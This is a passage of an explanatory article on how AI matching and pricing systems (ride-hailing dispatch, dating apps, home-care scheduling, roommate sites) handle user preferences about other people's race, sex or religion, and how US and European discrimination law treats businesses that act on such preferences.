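# Which User Preferences About Other People an AI Matching or Pricing System Should Refuse

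## What does an AI system do when it honors a preference about other people?

An allocation agent is an AI system that assigns people, goods or time slots among many users, or sets their prices, partly based on what those users say they want. Examples include programs that send drivers to passengers, choose which strangers appear on a dating app, or schedule care workers' visits to clients' homes. Most user requests concern the service, such as a short wait, a low price or a visit before nine. Some concern who the other party is, and these are preferences about persons. Companies that run allocation agents have to decide which of these preferences the software will act on and which it will refuse.

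A woman asks a ride app for a woman driver. An elderly client asks a home-care agency for a white aide. A tenant asks a roommate service for someone of her own religion. A home buyer asks a property-search assistant for a "safe area with people like us". Many people would readily grant the first request and balk at the second, though both ask for a worker from a particular group. Granting any of the four may harm someone outside the conversation, since a driver may lose a fare, an aide may lose a shift, a lodger may lose a room, or a seller may lose a buyer.

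### From a request to a match

Ride-hailing shows the mechanics best because companies and researchers have published a good deal about how their dispatch systems work. Uber at first matched each rider immediately with the closest free driver. In the example in Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, this makes one rider wait two minutes and another nine, for a total of eleven. If the system instead collects requests for a few seconds and considers them together, it swaps the two cars, so each rider waits four minutes and the total falls to eight.

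To match more people, the system needs a table of the possible pairs. In *Using real world patterns to improve matching*, Abeywickrama, Liang and Tan take three drivers and three passengers of Grab, a Southeast Asian ride company, and write the travel time for each of the nine possible pairs into a grid. They then use the Kuhn-Munkres algorithm, a standard procedure, to find the set of pairs with the lowest total travel time. A driver usually gets one of the nearest passengers, but not always the nearest.

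Dispatch systems in use consider more than travel time. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Every two seconds, it lists the candidate pairs of orders and drivers. For each pair, it predicts whether the driver will accept, whether either side will cancel and whether the trip will finish, and it combines those probabilities into a single weight. It then picks the one-to-one assignment with the highest total weight, completing the whole process within about a fifth of a second. A preference about other people can enter this process by removing a driver from an order's candidates or by changing the weight of that pair.

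Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are starting to be used in this pipeline, so far mostly before the matching itself. In ProfiLLM, a language model with 27 analytical tools analyzed DiDi's records and produced rules that sort the 348,464 users in one Brazilian city into 96 groups by behavior. It then wrote a profile of each group, which the dispatcher looks up when it scores a pair. In a 14-day live test, the total value of rides rose by 0.47 percent. In *RideSkill*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the scoring programs themselves, each with its own aim, such as the nearest pickup or the shortest detour, and tested the system in simulation on Manhattan trip data. Neither system calls a language model during dispatch, because doing so for every decision would take too long.

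Language models also work at the front end. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) covers DiMA, an assistant that works out from conversation what trip a user intends and plans the order. In conversation, users can ask for anything in their own words, including preferences that designers would not put on a menu, such as the home buyer's "people like us."

### Filters, weights and refusals

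Suppose the first of Uber's two riders asks for a woman driver, and a woman drives the car two minutes away from her while a man drives the other. The system can treat her request as a hard filter, which rules out any match that violates it. Zhao and colleagues give every infeasible pair of vehicle and order a score of minus infinity, and a filter on people can work the same way. The system can then no longer make the swap that saved three minutes. The first rider waits two minutes instead of four, and the second, who asked for nothing, waits nine instead of four.

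A soft preference raises or lowers the chance of a match without ruling any match out. If the system adds a penalty of *p* minutes to the match between the first rider and the man, the assignment containing that match scores 8 + *p*, against 11 for the alternative. The penalty therefore changes the result only if it exceeds three minutes, in which case the rider gets the same match as under the hard filter. When no woman is driving nearby, the filter leaves the rider without a car, whereas a soft preference still allows a match with a man if the extra wait for a woman outweighs the penalty. The weakest soft preference is a tie-breaker, a weight so small that it decides only between assignments that otherwise score the same. It would have no effect here because the two assignments differ by three minutes.

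Brar, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Compatibility Matching for Preference-Aware Ride-Hailing Systems*, write this trade as a formula. Their system maximizes the sum, over the chosen pairs, of

α × compatibility − (1 − α) × distance,

with both quantities scaled from 0 to 1. At α = 0 only distance counts, and at α = 1 only compatibility does. They tried it on 5 drivers and 13 passengers in a driving simulator, which is enough to show that the method runs and too little to show how it would behave in a city. Still, the formula makes plain that somebody has to choose α, and that the passenger usually does not.

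Commercial products mix these treatments. The dating app Hinge uses its users' preferences on age, distance, ethnicity and religion to guide its suggestions. Users can also mark some preferences as dealbreakers, and two people see each other only if each meets the other's dealbreakers. Hinge applies gender preferences strictly and does not let users loosen them. The rival app Coffee Meets Bagel, according to its *What to expect*, will suggest someone seven miles away to a user who asked for matches within five miles, unless the user has made distance a dealbreaker.

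Uber offers women riders a "Women Drivers" option when they order or reserve a trip, and a separate standing setting that only raises their chance of getting a woman driver on an ordinary ride. Uber's *Rides designed for women, by women* does not promise a match under either. The main obstacle is that most drivers are men, as Irving (2025) mentions in *Coming Soon*, the company's announcement of its first American trials. The "Women Drivers" option works much like a filter that the rider can lift. If no woman driver is free, the rider can wait, book for later, or take any driver. Such options have also led to lawsuits.

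Hard filters don't have to be based on traits. Uber, for example, won't match two people if either has ever given the other a one-star rating. This rule excludes a particular person because of a past interaction, without affecting others of the same sex or race.

A company can also charge users for applying a preference, whether or not the system applies it strictly. Hinge charges for filters on height and politics but offers those on ethnicity and religion for free. Neowin's *Tinder once joked about verifying height* reported that the height setting Tinder tested with paying subscribers was a preference rather than a hard filter.

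In the remaining cases, the system does not act on the preference. It either ignores the request without telling the user or refuses it with an explanation. The matches are the same either way, but a client who is told that the agency does not assign aides by race can choose to accept the next aide or leave. If the system silently ignores his request, he may go on believing that it is in force.

### Stated wishes and inferred ones

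Users state some preferences and reveal others through their behavior. Hinge learns from every like, and it warns users that if they skip a profile too quickly, the system may conclude that this person "and others like them" are not a match. Lyu and colleagues want their profiles to capture habits such as a driver's long-standing aversion to certain regions. The system never receives an inferred preference as a request it could decline, and the user may not know that she has it. A company that refuses every request for white aides can still end up honoring that preference if its software learns from which aides clients cancel.

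Lyu and colleagues add that their profiles describe the behavior of groups of users and leave out individual demographic attributes. This is reassuring about the system's inputs, but less so about its outputs. A driver who avoids a region also avoids the people who live there, and a neutral-looking feature can stand in for a trait the system never records.

It is usually easy to tell whether a preference concerns the service or the person. One test is whether the same individual could satisfy it by acting differently. Any driver can brake more gently, but a man can't satisfy a passenger who wants a woman by changing how he drives. *HCRide* (2025) builds its matching system around a service preference, the areas where drivers like to work, such as the streets near their homes, the airport or downtown. In a simulator study by Brar and colleagues, passengers labeled driving as calm or rash,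 and the system learned from measurements of speed, acceleration and jerk. Brar and colleagues also cite earlier research that did use preferences about the person, scoring each match on gender, age group, employer and openness to conversation.

To honor a preference about other people, the system must also know which of them fit it. Uber takes a driver's gender from government identification and guesses a rider's from the rider's first name, with a setting to correct mistakes. If a driver who has asked for women riders arrives and finds that the rider is not a woman, she may cancel and give that as the reason. This is awkward but workable for gender. An agency that honored requests for white aides would have to record or guess each aide's race and consult it for every shift.

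### Protected traits and two kinds of discrimination

Discrimination law restricts decisions based on protected traits, such as race, sex, religion and disability. The list of traits varies from country to country, and so do the kinds of decisions the law covers. For example, a rule for employers may not apply to a person choosing a flatmate.

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It requires neither hatred nor a false belief. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), which presents an economic model of a ride platform, distinguishes partiality, which is a belief, from discrimination, which concerns what passengers do. A passenger is partial to nonminority drivers if she believes, correctly or not, that their average ability is higher than that of minority drivers. Discrimination occurs when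 drivers fare differently because of their group rather than their individual attributes, even if passengers' beliefs about the averages are accurate. Similarly, a learning system can pick up an accurate statistical pattern and still treat an individual worse for belonging to a group.

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American law, arises when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient justification. Suppose a care agency's software favors aides who live within ten minutes of the client. The rule does not mention race, but in a segregated city it may keep most Black aides out of the districts with the best-paid work. The agency would then have to show that the rule is necessary for punctuality or another important purpose.

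The US federal agencies that enforce the second idea, disparate impact, are moving away from it. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its own regulations on the subject and leave the question to the courts (HUD, 2026). The legal protection will probably survive such a step but become harder to enforce, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and by October the employment regulator was close to withdrawing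 decades-old guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These changes concern neutral rules with unequal effects, whereas an allocation agent that filters people by race falls under the ban on direct discrimination.

### One policy for thousands of requests

When one passenger turns down a taxi, its driver can still pick up others. But an allocation agent applies one policy to everyone's requests, so it repeatedly applies whatever weight it gives a preference. The DiDi dispatcher in the city that Lyu and colleagues studied serves 333,166 active passengers and 12,128 active drivers, and it runs a round of assignments every two seconds, or 43,200 a day.

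Clients' preferences against a worker can together exclude that worker as completely as a ban would, even if the software uses each preference only to break ties. If ten equally suitable aides are free, nine clients each need a visit, and the software assigns the visits at random, each aide has a 90 percent chance of work. If one client prefers not to have a particular aide, the software sends someone else to that client and assigns the other eight visits at random among the nine remaining aides, so the aide's chance of work falls to 89 percent. If *k* of the nine clients hold the same preference, the chance is (9 − *k*) / (10 − *k*), which is 80 percent when five clients hold it, 50 percent when eight do, and zero when all nine do.

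When few clients share a preference, though, a central allocator can assign the aide to other clients, and the aide suffers almost no harm. It may do this better than clients choosing one by one would. The harm a preference does therefore depends on how many others hold it, which the company can see but no single user can.

A system that learns preferences can also apply them to people who do not hold them. ProfiLLM uses 96 profiles for 348,464 users, an average of about 3,600 people per profile. A passenger who has never minded who drives her still gets scores based on her group's habits.

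The person a preference excludes has little evidence of it and little chance to contest it. Uber assures men who drive that they can still accept any trip "that they get offered", which is true, but the preference takes effect earlier, when the system decides which drivers to offer the trip to. No passenger turns the driver away, so he has no one to persuade and no refusal to complain about. Withholding an answer does not protect Hinge users either, because anyone who answers "prefer not to say" to a question about family plans or drinking is hidden from everyone who has set a dealbreaker on that question. Hinge says that if all its users could set unlimited dealbreakers, everyone's pool of possible partners would shrink. The company has a commercial reason to say this, since it sells the extra filters, but the arithmetic is the same as for the aides.

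## When does the law forbid a business to act on a customer's preference?

An American employer that treats a worker worse because of her race cannot defend itself by saying that its customers wanted it to. This is the customer-preference rule, and it also holds for sex, religion and national origin, with narrow exceptions. Most of the cases concern assignments made by managers, but an agency that hands its schedule to an allocation agent is still the employer, so the rule covers the software's assignments too.

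### Aides taken off the schedule

Home care has produced some of the clearest recent cases. In July 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, sued ACARE, a Brooklyn company that supplied home health aides under the name Four Seasons. According to the EEOC (2023), the company removed Black and Hispanic aides from clients' homes when clients asked it to, and the aides lost their jobs if it couldn't reassign them.

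ACARE settled in September 2024 for $400,000, which goes to the affected aides. The EEOC's *Four Seasons Licensed Home Care Agency to Pay $400,000* (2024) lists the other terms of the consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The company may not assign aides according to clients' preferences about race or national origin. It must also revise its policies, train its managers in the law and report complaints. The trade publication HR Dive noted that the decree records ACARE's denial of wrongdoing.

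In February 2026 the EEOC sued Mid-Michigan Home Health & Hospice, which helps clients in central Michigan bathe. The EEOC (2026) alleges that over two months the company sent a Black nursing assistant to the town of Grand Blanc five times and three white colleagues an average of more than 45 times each. When she asked why a white assistant hired after her was getting more hours, the HR director allegedly answered that patients in the area were "from old times" and did not care for Black people. According to HR Dive's summary of the complaint, she lived near Grand Blanc, but the company often scheduled her for patients 90 miles away and did not pay for mileage or gas, although she drove her own car. It fired her less than two days after she questioned the loss of several visits. The EEOC has to prove these allegations, and the company did not respond to HR Dive's request for comment.

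If the account is right, the company was acting on a belief about a whole town, and some of the clients it kept her away from may not have minded who bathed them. A system does the same thing when it learns from cancellations in one district and applies the pattern to the next client there. The rule covers both cases, because courts apply it even when a company only perceives a preference. In recent guidance quoted by HR Dive, the EEOC calls decisions based on clients' racial preferences intentional discrimination, "just as unlawful" as decisions based on the employer's own. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact has not affected these cases.

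### From flight attendants to nursing assistants

The rule grew out of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. During the Senate debate, Senator McClellan proposed exempting any employer who believed, on substantial evidence, that hiring by one of these traits would benefit the business or its "good will". The Senate rejected the amendment 61 to 30. Customers' attitudes are a large part of good will, so the vote suggests that Congress considered the argument from customer preference and rejected it. The vote is not conclusive, because the amendment was so broad that one of the bill's managers said it would nullify the whole title.

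The leading case is *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways*, which a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, decided in 1971. Celio Diaz applied to be a cabin attendant in 1967, and Pan Am rejected him because it hired only women. The airline had strong evidence for this policy. The trial court found that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, that women were better at reassuring anxious passengers, and that sex was the best available way to screen applicants. A psychiatrist testified that people in an airplane cabin have special psychological needs.

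The appeals court left these findings standing and ruled for Diaz anyway. The statute permits sex discrimination only where it is reasonably "necessary" to the business, and the court held that convenience was not enough. An airline's main purpose is to carry people safely from one place to another. Pleasant service matters but is tangential to that purpose, and Pan Am itself still had 283 male stewards on some of its foreign flights. The court thought it would be absurd to let passengers' prejudices decide the case, when overcoming those prejudices was a large part of the Act's purpose. Under the ruling, a company may take customers' preferences into account only when it could not otherwise perform the primary service it offers.

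Pan Am lost even though it had good evidence of what its customers preferred. A platform with millions of ratings can measure its customers' preferences far more precisely than an airline could in 1967, but under *Diaz* that precision doesn't strengthen its defense. The superior performance Pan Am cited was partly a reaction qualification, a feature that makes someone better at a job only because of how customers respond to it.

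Southwest Airlines tried to use the exception that *Diaz* had left open. In December 1970, before its first flight, the company had $143 in the bank and over $100,000 in debts. Its advertising agency suggested an image of feminine youth to attract businessmen, and Southwest became the "love" airline, with an all-female cabin crew in hot pants. Gregory Wilson sued on behalf of more than 100 rejected male applicants. In *Wilson v. Southwest Airlines Co.* (1981), a federal trial court in Texas asked whether the job required a worker of one sex and, if so, whether that requirement was reasonably necessary to the essence of the business. It answered no to both. The crew's main tasks were safety instruction, boarding and drinks, which men could do as well, and the "love" image only affected how the crew did them.

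Southwest's evidence was also weaker than Pan Am's. In its own 1979 survey, passengers ranked courteous hostesses fifth in importance, behind factors like punctual departures. The judge added that the airline had encouraged the preference it was citing. He also rejected the argument that profit was the essence of the business, since any employer could say that. Under this reasoning, a company can't excuse discrimination by showing that it would lose money if it stopped.

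The judge distinguished a 1979 case in which a California trial court let an oil company reserve a marketing job for men because clients in Latin America and Southeast Asia supposedly would not deal with a woman. A federal appeals court rejected that defense in 1981, the same year as *Wilson*. So even if a company would lose its foreign business by ignoring its customers' preference, that may not justify hiring only men.

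Brenda Chaney's case applied the rule to a nursing home, where the customers were frail and lived on the premises. Chaney was a nursing assistant at Plainfield, an Indiana home that honored residents' racial preferences. Her daily assignment sheet noted that one resident, Marjorie Latshaw, "Prefers No Black CNAs" (certified nursing assistants). Chaney often went home in tears. She once found Latshaw on the ground, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a white colleague.

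Plainfield won in the trial court, but in *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010) the Seventh Circuit held that the policy violated Title VII by creating a hostile work environment, and it sent the case back for further proceedings. Plainfield had argued that state and federal law gave residents a right to choose who cared for them. The court replied that Indiana's regulations gave residents access to providers of their choice, so a resident could bring in a white aide at her own expense. The regulations did not entitle her to have the home assign its own staff by race, and federal law would have prevailed if they had.

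The home also said that the policy protected Black employees from abuse. The court thought the home had better ways to protect them. It could have told residents about its nondiscrimination policy before admitting them and obtained their written consent, tried to change a resident's behavior, or let any employee ask for protection from a resident who harassed her. The last option resembles Uber's rule on one-star ratings because the exclusion is based on what a particular person did. It also leaves the choice to the worker.

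Chaney saw her restriction in writing every day, and the humiliation was part of her claim. An aide whom software leaves off a client's list without her knowledge has a claim too, because Title VII also covers the terms of a job, including who gets which work. The Supreme Court made such claims easier to bring in 2024, when it held in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* that a worker who challenges a transfer must show some harm to the terms of her employment, but not a significant one. An aide who gets fewer or more distant visits because of a soft preference could plausibly meet that standard, but she would need to find out that the preference was the reason.

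The rule also applies when a business acts without hostility. The Seventh Circuit cited as precedent a 1999 ruling against the Parker Group, a telemarketing firm that had Black callers ring Black voters and white callers ring white voters in its get-out-the-vote calls because it thought voters would respond better. The firm was in effect running a matching system with race as an input, and the court in that case found this unlawful.

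### The occupational requirement

Under an exception in Title VII, an employer may select workers by religion, sex or national origin where the trait is a bona fide occupational qualification, meaning one "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of that particular business. The exception also covers employment agencies that classify or refer workers (text on GovInfo). Other laws call this kind of exception an occupational requirement.

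Courts don't all use the same test. Perkins (2025), in *Title VII's Limits*, reviews the decisions on sex and finds that employers have to show some combination of four things:

- The requirement relates to the essence or central mission of the business.
- It relates to the worker's ability to do the job.
- The employer has a basis in fact for it, for instance that all or nearly all members of one sex can't do the work.
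- No reasonable alternative to discrimination exists.

Congress deliberately left race out of the exception. *Other Forms of Discrimination and Defenses Under Title VII* describes the omission as a decision to prohibit all racial classifications in employment. Perkins infers that Congress and American society regarded differences between the sexes as more real than differences between races.

Legitimate preferences can be hard to separate from national-origin discrimination. The senators who managed the bill gave a French restaurant's preference for a French cook as an example of legitimate selection, and a client's request for a Polish aide can seem similar. If she needs someone who speaks Polish, the agency can match on language, not ancestry. The senators also gave the example of a business that seeks customers from a religious group and prefers a salesman of that religion. That preference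 is based solely on what customers want, so the legislative record is less consistent than the rule that courts later drew from it.

Unlike American law, European law allows race to be an occupational requirement in very limited circumstances. The official notes to Britain's Equality Act give the example of casting a Black actor as Othello. An American producer who casts by race has to rely on freedom of expression instead.

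Courts can also read the exception broadly. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court let Alabama bar women from about three quarters of its prison guard jobs, on the theory that male inmates would assault them because they were women. Perkins points out that the Court cited only two incidents, neither involving a guard, and never asked how often inmates attacked men. Applied to customers, the Court's reasoning would give an employer a stronger excuse to exclude a worker the more hostile its customers are to her. Courts have mostly confined the argument to prisons and institutions for vulnerable people. Perkins argues that judges in these cases often rely on "common sense" when they should ask for evidence.

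### Why a wish about sex can prevail in the bathroom

American courts let a client's preference about a worker's sex prevail mainly to protect bodily privacy. In 1964, Representative Goodell defended adding sex to the exception with the example of an elderly woman who wants a female nurse. Courts have since recognized a privacy interest where people undress, sleep or perform bodily functions, as the Texas court noted in a footnote to *Wilson*. In *Fesel v. Masonic Home* (1978), a Delaware court accepted a nursing home's refusal to hire a male aide because many of its female residents would not consent to intimate care from a man. The requirement went to the essence of the business because an aide can't do the job if residents refuse his care.

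Plainfield relied on such cases to argue that if a home may honor a woman's request for a female aide, it may also honor a request for a white one. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument, reasoning that undressing in front of someone of the opposite sex offends a privacy interest that has nothing to do with race. It noted that the law tolerates same-sex changing rooms but not whites-only rooms.

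Perkins cites legal scholars who regard the privacy cases as customer preference in disguise, and they have a point. A white client may refuse a bath from a Black aide as firmly as a woman refuses one from a man. The law separates the two cases by judging which reasons for refusing deserve protection, since the client withholds consent in both. Most people accept that exposing one's body to the other sex is a special kind of exposure, and the law follows that view. Perkins worries that judges fix current ideas about gender in law when they do this. That is a good reason to limit the privacy exception to cases that fit its rationale, but not obviously a reason to abolish it.

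A scheduler can stay close to the privacy rationale by attaching the preference to the task. A client may have good grounds to ask for a woman when she needs help in the shower, but not when she needs help with shopping. An agency that marks her whole file "women only" takes far more work away from its male aides than her privacy requires. The agency is also required to look for reasonable alternatives, so if it can give a male aide other visits of equal value, it has no need to turn him down for the job.

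### Patients who ask for a different doctor

Hospitals face an extra constraint with these requests because they can't treat a competent adult against her will. An American hospital with an emergency department also can't simply turn away a patient who insults the staff, because federal law requires it to screen and stabilize anyone who arrives in an emergency. JURIST's *Discriminatory Patient Choice and the Need for Legal Reforms* (2011) read *Chaney* as placing the health worker's right above the patient's demand. That is true of how an institution assigns its own staff, but the patient can still refuse care from the assigned worker, and the hospital then has to decide whether to find someone else.

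When a patient asks for a doctor of a particular sex, hospitals commonly try to provide one, especially for gynecology and other intimate examinations. They don't promise to, because the only doctor on duty at night may be a man. A patient who asked for a woman can then accept him or wait. A rider who asks Uber for a woman driver has a similar choice.

Patients' requests based on race are harder to judge. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016, Kimani Paul-Emile and three colleagues advised doctors to consider the patient's medical condition, her capacity to make decisions, the available options, the reasons for the request and its effect on the physician. Under this approach, doctors would respond differently to a patient confused by dementia than to a lucid patient who is bigoted. The reasons matter because a patient from a minority may ask for a doctor of the same background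 out of fear or past mistreatment. This advice guides clinical judgment, but Title VII still applies. In 2013, a nurse sued a hospital in Flint, Michigan, after a father demanded that no Black nurse care for his newborn and staff posted a note to that effect. The hospital settled the case.

Some institutions have since adopted firmer policies. The Mayo Clinic's 2017 policy tells staff to step in, address the behavior, explain what the clinic expects and report the incident. Since 2020, NHS hospitals in England have been able to withhold non-emergency care from patients who subject staff to racist or sexist abuse. Neither policy requires a hospital to match staff to patients by race.

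### Customers' wishes in European law

The EU Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, reached a similar rule in a 2008 case about Feryn, a Belgian company that fitted garage doors. While the company was looking for installers, one of its directors said publicly that he could not hire "immigrants" because customers did not want to let them into their homes. Belgium's equality body took the company to court, although no rejected applicant had come forward. The EU court held that such a statement is itself direct discrimination in recruitment, because it is likely to deter people from applying. The statement also created a presumption that the company hired in a discriminatory way, which Feryn would have to rebut.

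The customers' reluctance did not excuse the company. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court in the case, remarked that the claim about customers, if true, only illustrated that markets won't cure discrimination. *Feryn* matters in practice for platforms because workers can learn something about their chances from a menu that lets clients choose an aide's ethnicity, even before the software has made any matches.

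The Court directly addressed a customer's wish in *Bougnaoui* (2017). Asma Bougnaoui, a design engineer at the French consultancy Micropole, wore an Islamic headscarf. After she had worked at a customer's site, the customer complained that the scarf had upset some of its staff and asked that there be "no veil" next time. Micropole asked her to comply and dismissed her when she refused. The Court held that an occupational requirement must follow objectively from the nature of the work or the context in which it takes place. An employer's willingness to satisfy a customer is subjective and does not qualify.

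On the same day, however, the Court decided in *Achbita* that a company may have a general rule forbidding staff who deal with customers to wear any visible sign of belief. Such a rule may be indirect discrimination, which the employer can try to justify. In 2021 the Court added that the employer must show a real need for the rule, and that customers' wishes may count towards this, such as parents' wish for neutral childcare workers. An employer can therefore consider customers' wishes when setting a general rule, but can't remove one woman because a customer objects to her headscarf. This distinction can be hard to maintain in practice, since the customers who make neutrality seem necessary may be the ones who dislike headscarves.

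Britain gives more weight to clients' feelings for certain personal services. The official notes to the Equality Act 2010 suggest that an outreach worker for unemployed Muslim women might have to be a woman, because some of them would not use the service if a man provided it. The argument is the same as in *Fesel*, although this job does not involve undressing clients.

### The instruction to discriminate

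In the EU, a customer who instructs a business to discriminate against people on grounds of racial or ethnic origin can be liable, as well as the business that carries out the instruction. Directive 2000/43, the EU's race equality law, counts such an instruction as discrimination.

Section 111 of Britain's Equality Act forbids a person to instruct, cause or induce someone else to discriminate unlawfully against a third person, whether or not the other person obeys. Anyone who suffers a detriment as a result can sue, including the person who received the instruction, such as a recruiter who loses a contract after refusing it. But the section applies only if the Act already restricts how the person giving the instruction may treat the person receiving it, as it does between an employer and an employee. The Act generally doesn't regulate how a private customer treats a business, so a householder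 who asks an agency for a white carer may fall outside section 111. An agency that sends a white carer for that reason is still liable, because it has itself discriminated.

The Brussels office of Adecco, a temporary employment agency, marked some clients' files "BBB", after *Blanc Bleu Belge*, a breed of cattle. The code meant that the client wanted only white Belgian workers, and the agency applied it as a hard filter. In 2015 an appeal court in Brussels held the company liable, although the preference had come from its clients.

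In the United States, the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1997) says staffing firms must assign jobs without discrimination, and a company can be liable for interfering with someone's job opportunities even if it doesn't employ that person. According to FindLaw's *EEOC Policy Guidance On The Application Of Civil Rights Laws*, a client can be liable for requesting a different worker because of age, sex or race, and a staffing firm can be liable for complying. The EEOC has sued WorkSmart Staffing in Alabama over such a request. According to Fisher Phillips' *EEOC Sues Staffing Firm Over Client's Alleged Male-Only Hiring Request*, the agency alleges that from 2020 to 2023 the firm kept women out of laboring jobs at an electrical recycling company whose managers had said they would accept only men.

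An allocation agent is in the same legal position as a staffing firm. The company operating it cannot defend acting on "no Black aides" by pointing out that a client typed the words, or that they went into a settings field that nobody on its staff reads. It must make the match as if the client had not asked, and it must not pass the request on. If a user's AI assistant forwards "white carer preferred" to several agencies, the company behind the assistant has helped to deliver an instruction to discriminate, even though it assigns no carers itself. How far that company would be liable depends on the country and on its relationship with the agencies, whose own duty not to obey the instruction is much clearer.

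### When the person moved is another customer

In all these cases the customer's preference harmed a worker, but many matching systems pair customers with one another, as airlines do when they assign seats. In December 2015 Renee Rabinowitz, a retired lawyer in her eighties, was sitting in business class on an El Al flight from Newark to Tel Aviv. An ultra-Orthodox man in the next seat did not want to sit beside a woman. A flight attendant offered her another seat, describing it as better, and she moved. She sued under Israel's law against discrimination in products and services.

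In 2017 a Jerusalem court ruled that El Al crew may not, at a neighbor's request, ask a passenger to change seats because of her sex. It ordered the airline to instruct its crews accordingly and awarded 6,500 shekels, about $1,800, to a woman who had been asked to move. The request itself was unlawful, so it made no difference that she had agreed or that the new seat may have been just as good. El Al could still have offered to move the man who objected to sitting beside her. The same reasoning would apply to a booking system that invites a woman to switch seats, perhaps with a small discount, after the man beside her ticks a box asking not to sit next to a woman.

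### Workers outside employment law

Title VII protects employees. Many platforms classify their workers as independent contractors, but that label does not determine whether a worker is an employee under the statute. The EEOC's 1997 guidance lists sixteen factors for deciding, including who controls when, where and how the work is done, who supplies the equipment, whether pay is by the hour or by the job, and who can end the relationship. In one of its examples, a staffing firm places an accountant with a client. Her contract calls her an independent contractor, but the client supervises her, sets her hours and provides her equipment. Under the guidance, she is an employee of both the client and the staffing firm.

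Many home-care agencies would meet this test easily. A ride-hailing driver is harder to classify. She brings her own car, chooses her hours and earns money by the trip, which suggests she is a contractor, but driving is the platform's regular business and the company can end her access to it. Title VII also applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, so it does not cover a client who hires one aide for herself, and it may not cover a website that only introduces clients to aides.

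In the United States, Section 1981, a statute dating to 1866, also bans racial discrimination in making and performing contracts, and courts have applied it to independent contractors. It does not cover sex or religion. EU law leaves a smaller gap because its equality directives extend to access to self-employment. In 2023 the Court of Justice applied one of them to a freelance video editor in Poland who lost his contracts with the public broadcaster after he and his partner posted a video supporting same-sex couples.

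Federal law therefore bars an American platform that uses contractors from assigning work by race, much as it bars an employer. A contractor who objects to work being assigned by sex may have to rely on state law, such as California's Unruh Act, which forbids businesses to discriminate.

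## Why may people choose roommates and partners by traits that an employer may not use?

An employer with fifty workers may not hire only Christians, but any of those workers may look for a Christian roommate. The law mostly lets people choose whom they live with, date or marry for reasons it would not accept from a business. A matching service falls between the two because it is a business whose customers are making a private choice. American judges considered this problem in a lawsuit that began in 2003 over a roommate website and reached its last appeal in 2012.

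### A website that required answers

Two fair housing organizations sued Roommate.com under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in the sale or rental of a dwelling. The site matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one, and early in the case it had about 150,000 active listings. Before anyone could search or post, they had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, then say what they would accept in a roommate on the same three points. Someone looking for a room could agree to live with straight or gay men, only straight men, only gay men, or no men. The site excluded matches that conflicted with these answers, so it did not email a gay man about a room whose owner had ruled out gay men.

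Roommates.com's first defense was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects a website from liability for content that other people provide, unless the site is itself responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on this defense in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Eight of the eleven judges who heard the case held that the company had lost this protection for most of what the site did.

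The majority ruled on each part of the site separately. The company had no immunity for its questions, because it had written them and made people answer them. It had none for the answers on the profile pages either, because it had helped develop them by making users pick from its own options. The search and email systems also lost immunity, because the company had designed them to use the same answers to limit which rooms people could find. The company kept immunity only for the "Additional Comments", a blank box where users described themselves and the roommate they wanted. Some users wrote that they preferred white men or did not want "black muslims", but the site had not asked for such remarks and published them as written.

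Under the court's test, a site loses immunity if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality. An ordinary search engine does not do this when someone searches for "white roommate". Judge McKeown, who dissented with two colleagues, objected that interactive websites exist to sort and search users' information, and that the majority had confused whether a site is immune with whether its conduct is unlawful. Her first objection has some merit, because a menu and a search box can both find someone a white roommate. The main difference is that the site chose the criteria in the menu.

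An assistant built on a language model makes this distinction even harder to draw. Suppose it asks what a user wants in a roommate, he types "white male", and the model turns those words into a search condition. The question is as neutral as the blank box, but the system then filters listings as Roommate.com did. In *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2007), the opinion that the 2008 ruling replaced, the court had protected the comments partly because the site did not use them "to limit or channel access to listings". It also doubted that Congress had meant to protect a site that hid "Whites Only" listings from its Black and Asian members. The assistant's owner could argue that the assistant is only a better search engine, but relying on immunity would be unwise.

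### The law stops at the front door

The 2008 ruling settled only that the organizations could sue over these functions. The trial court then found that the functions violated the Fair Housing Act, ordered the company to stop, and awarded the organizations $494,714.40 in attorneys' fees. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012), a panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed all of this because it concluded that the Act does not apply to choosing a roommate.

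The court started with the word "dwelling", which the Act defines as a building, or a portion of one, that a family occupies or could occupy as a residence. A bedroom might count as a portion, but then so might "a bottom bunk and half an armoire". The court found it more practical to treat a dwelling as an independent living unit. It also doubted that Congress in the 1960s had meant to make women accept men as roommates. (Congress actually added sex to the Act in 1974, but the same doubt applies to that year.)

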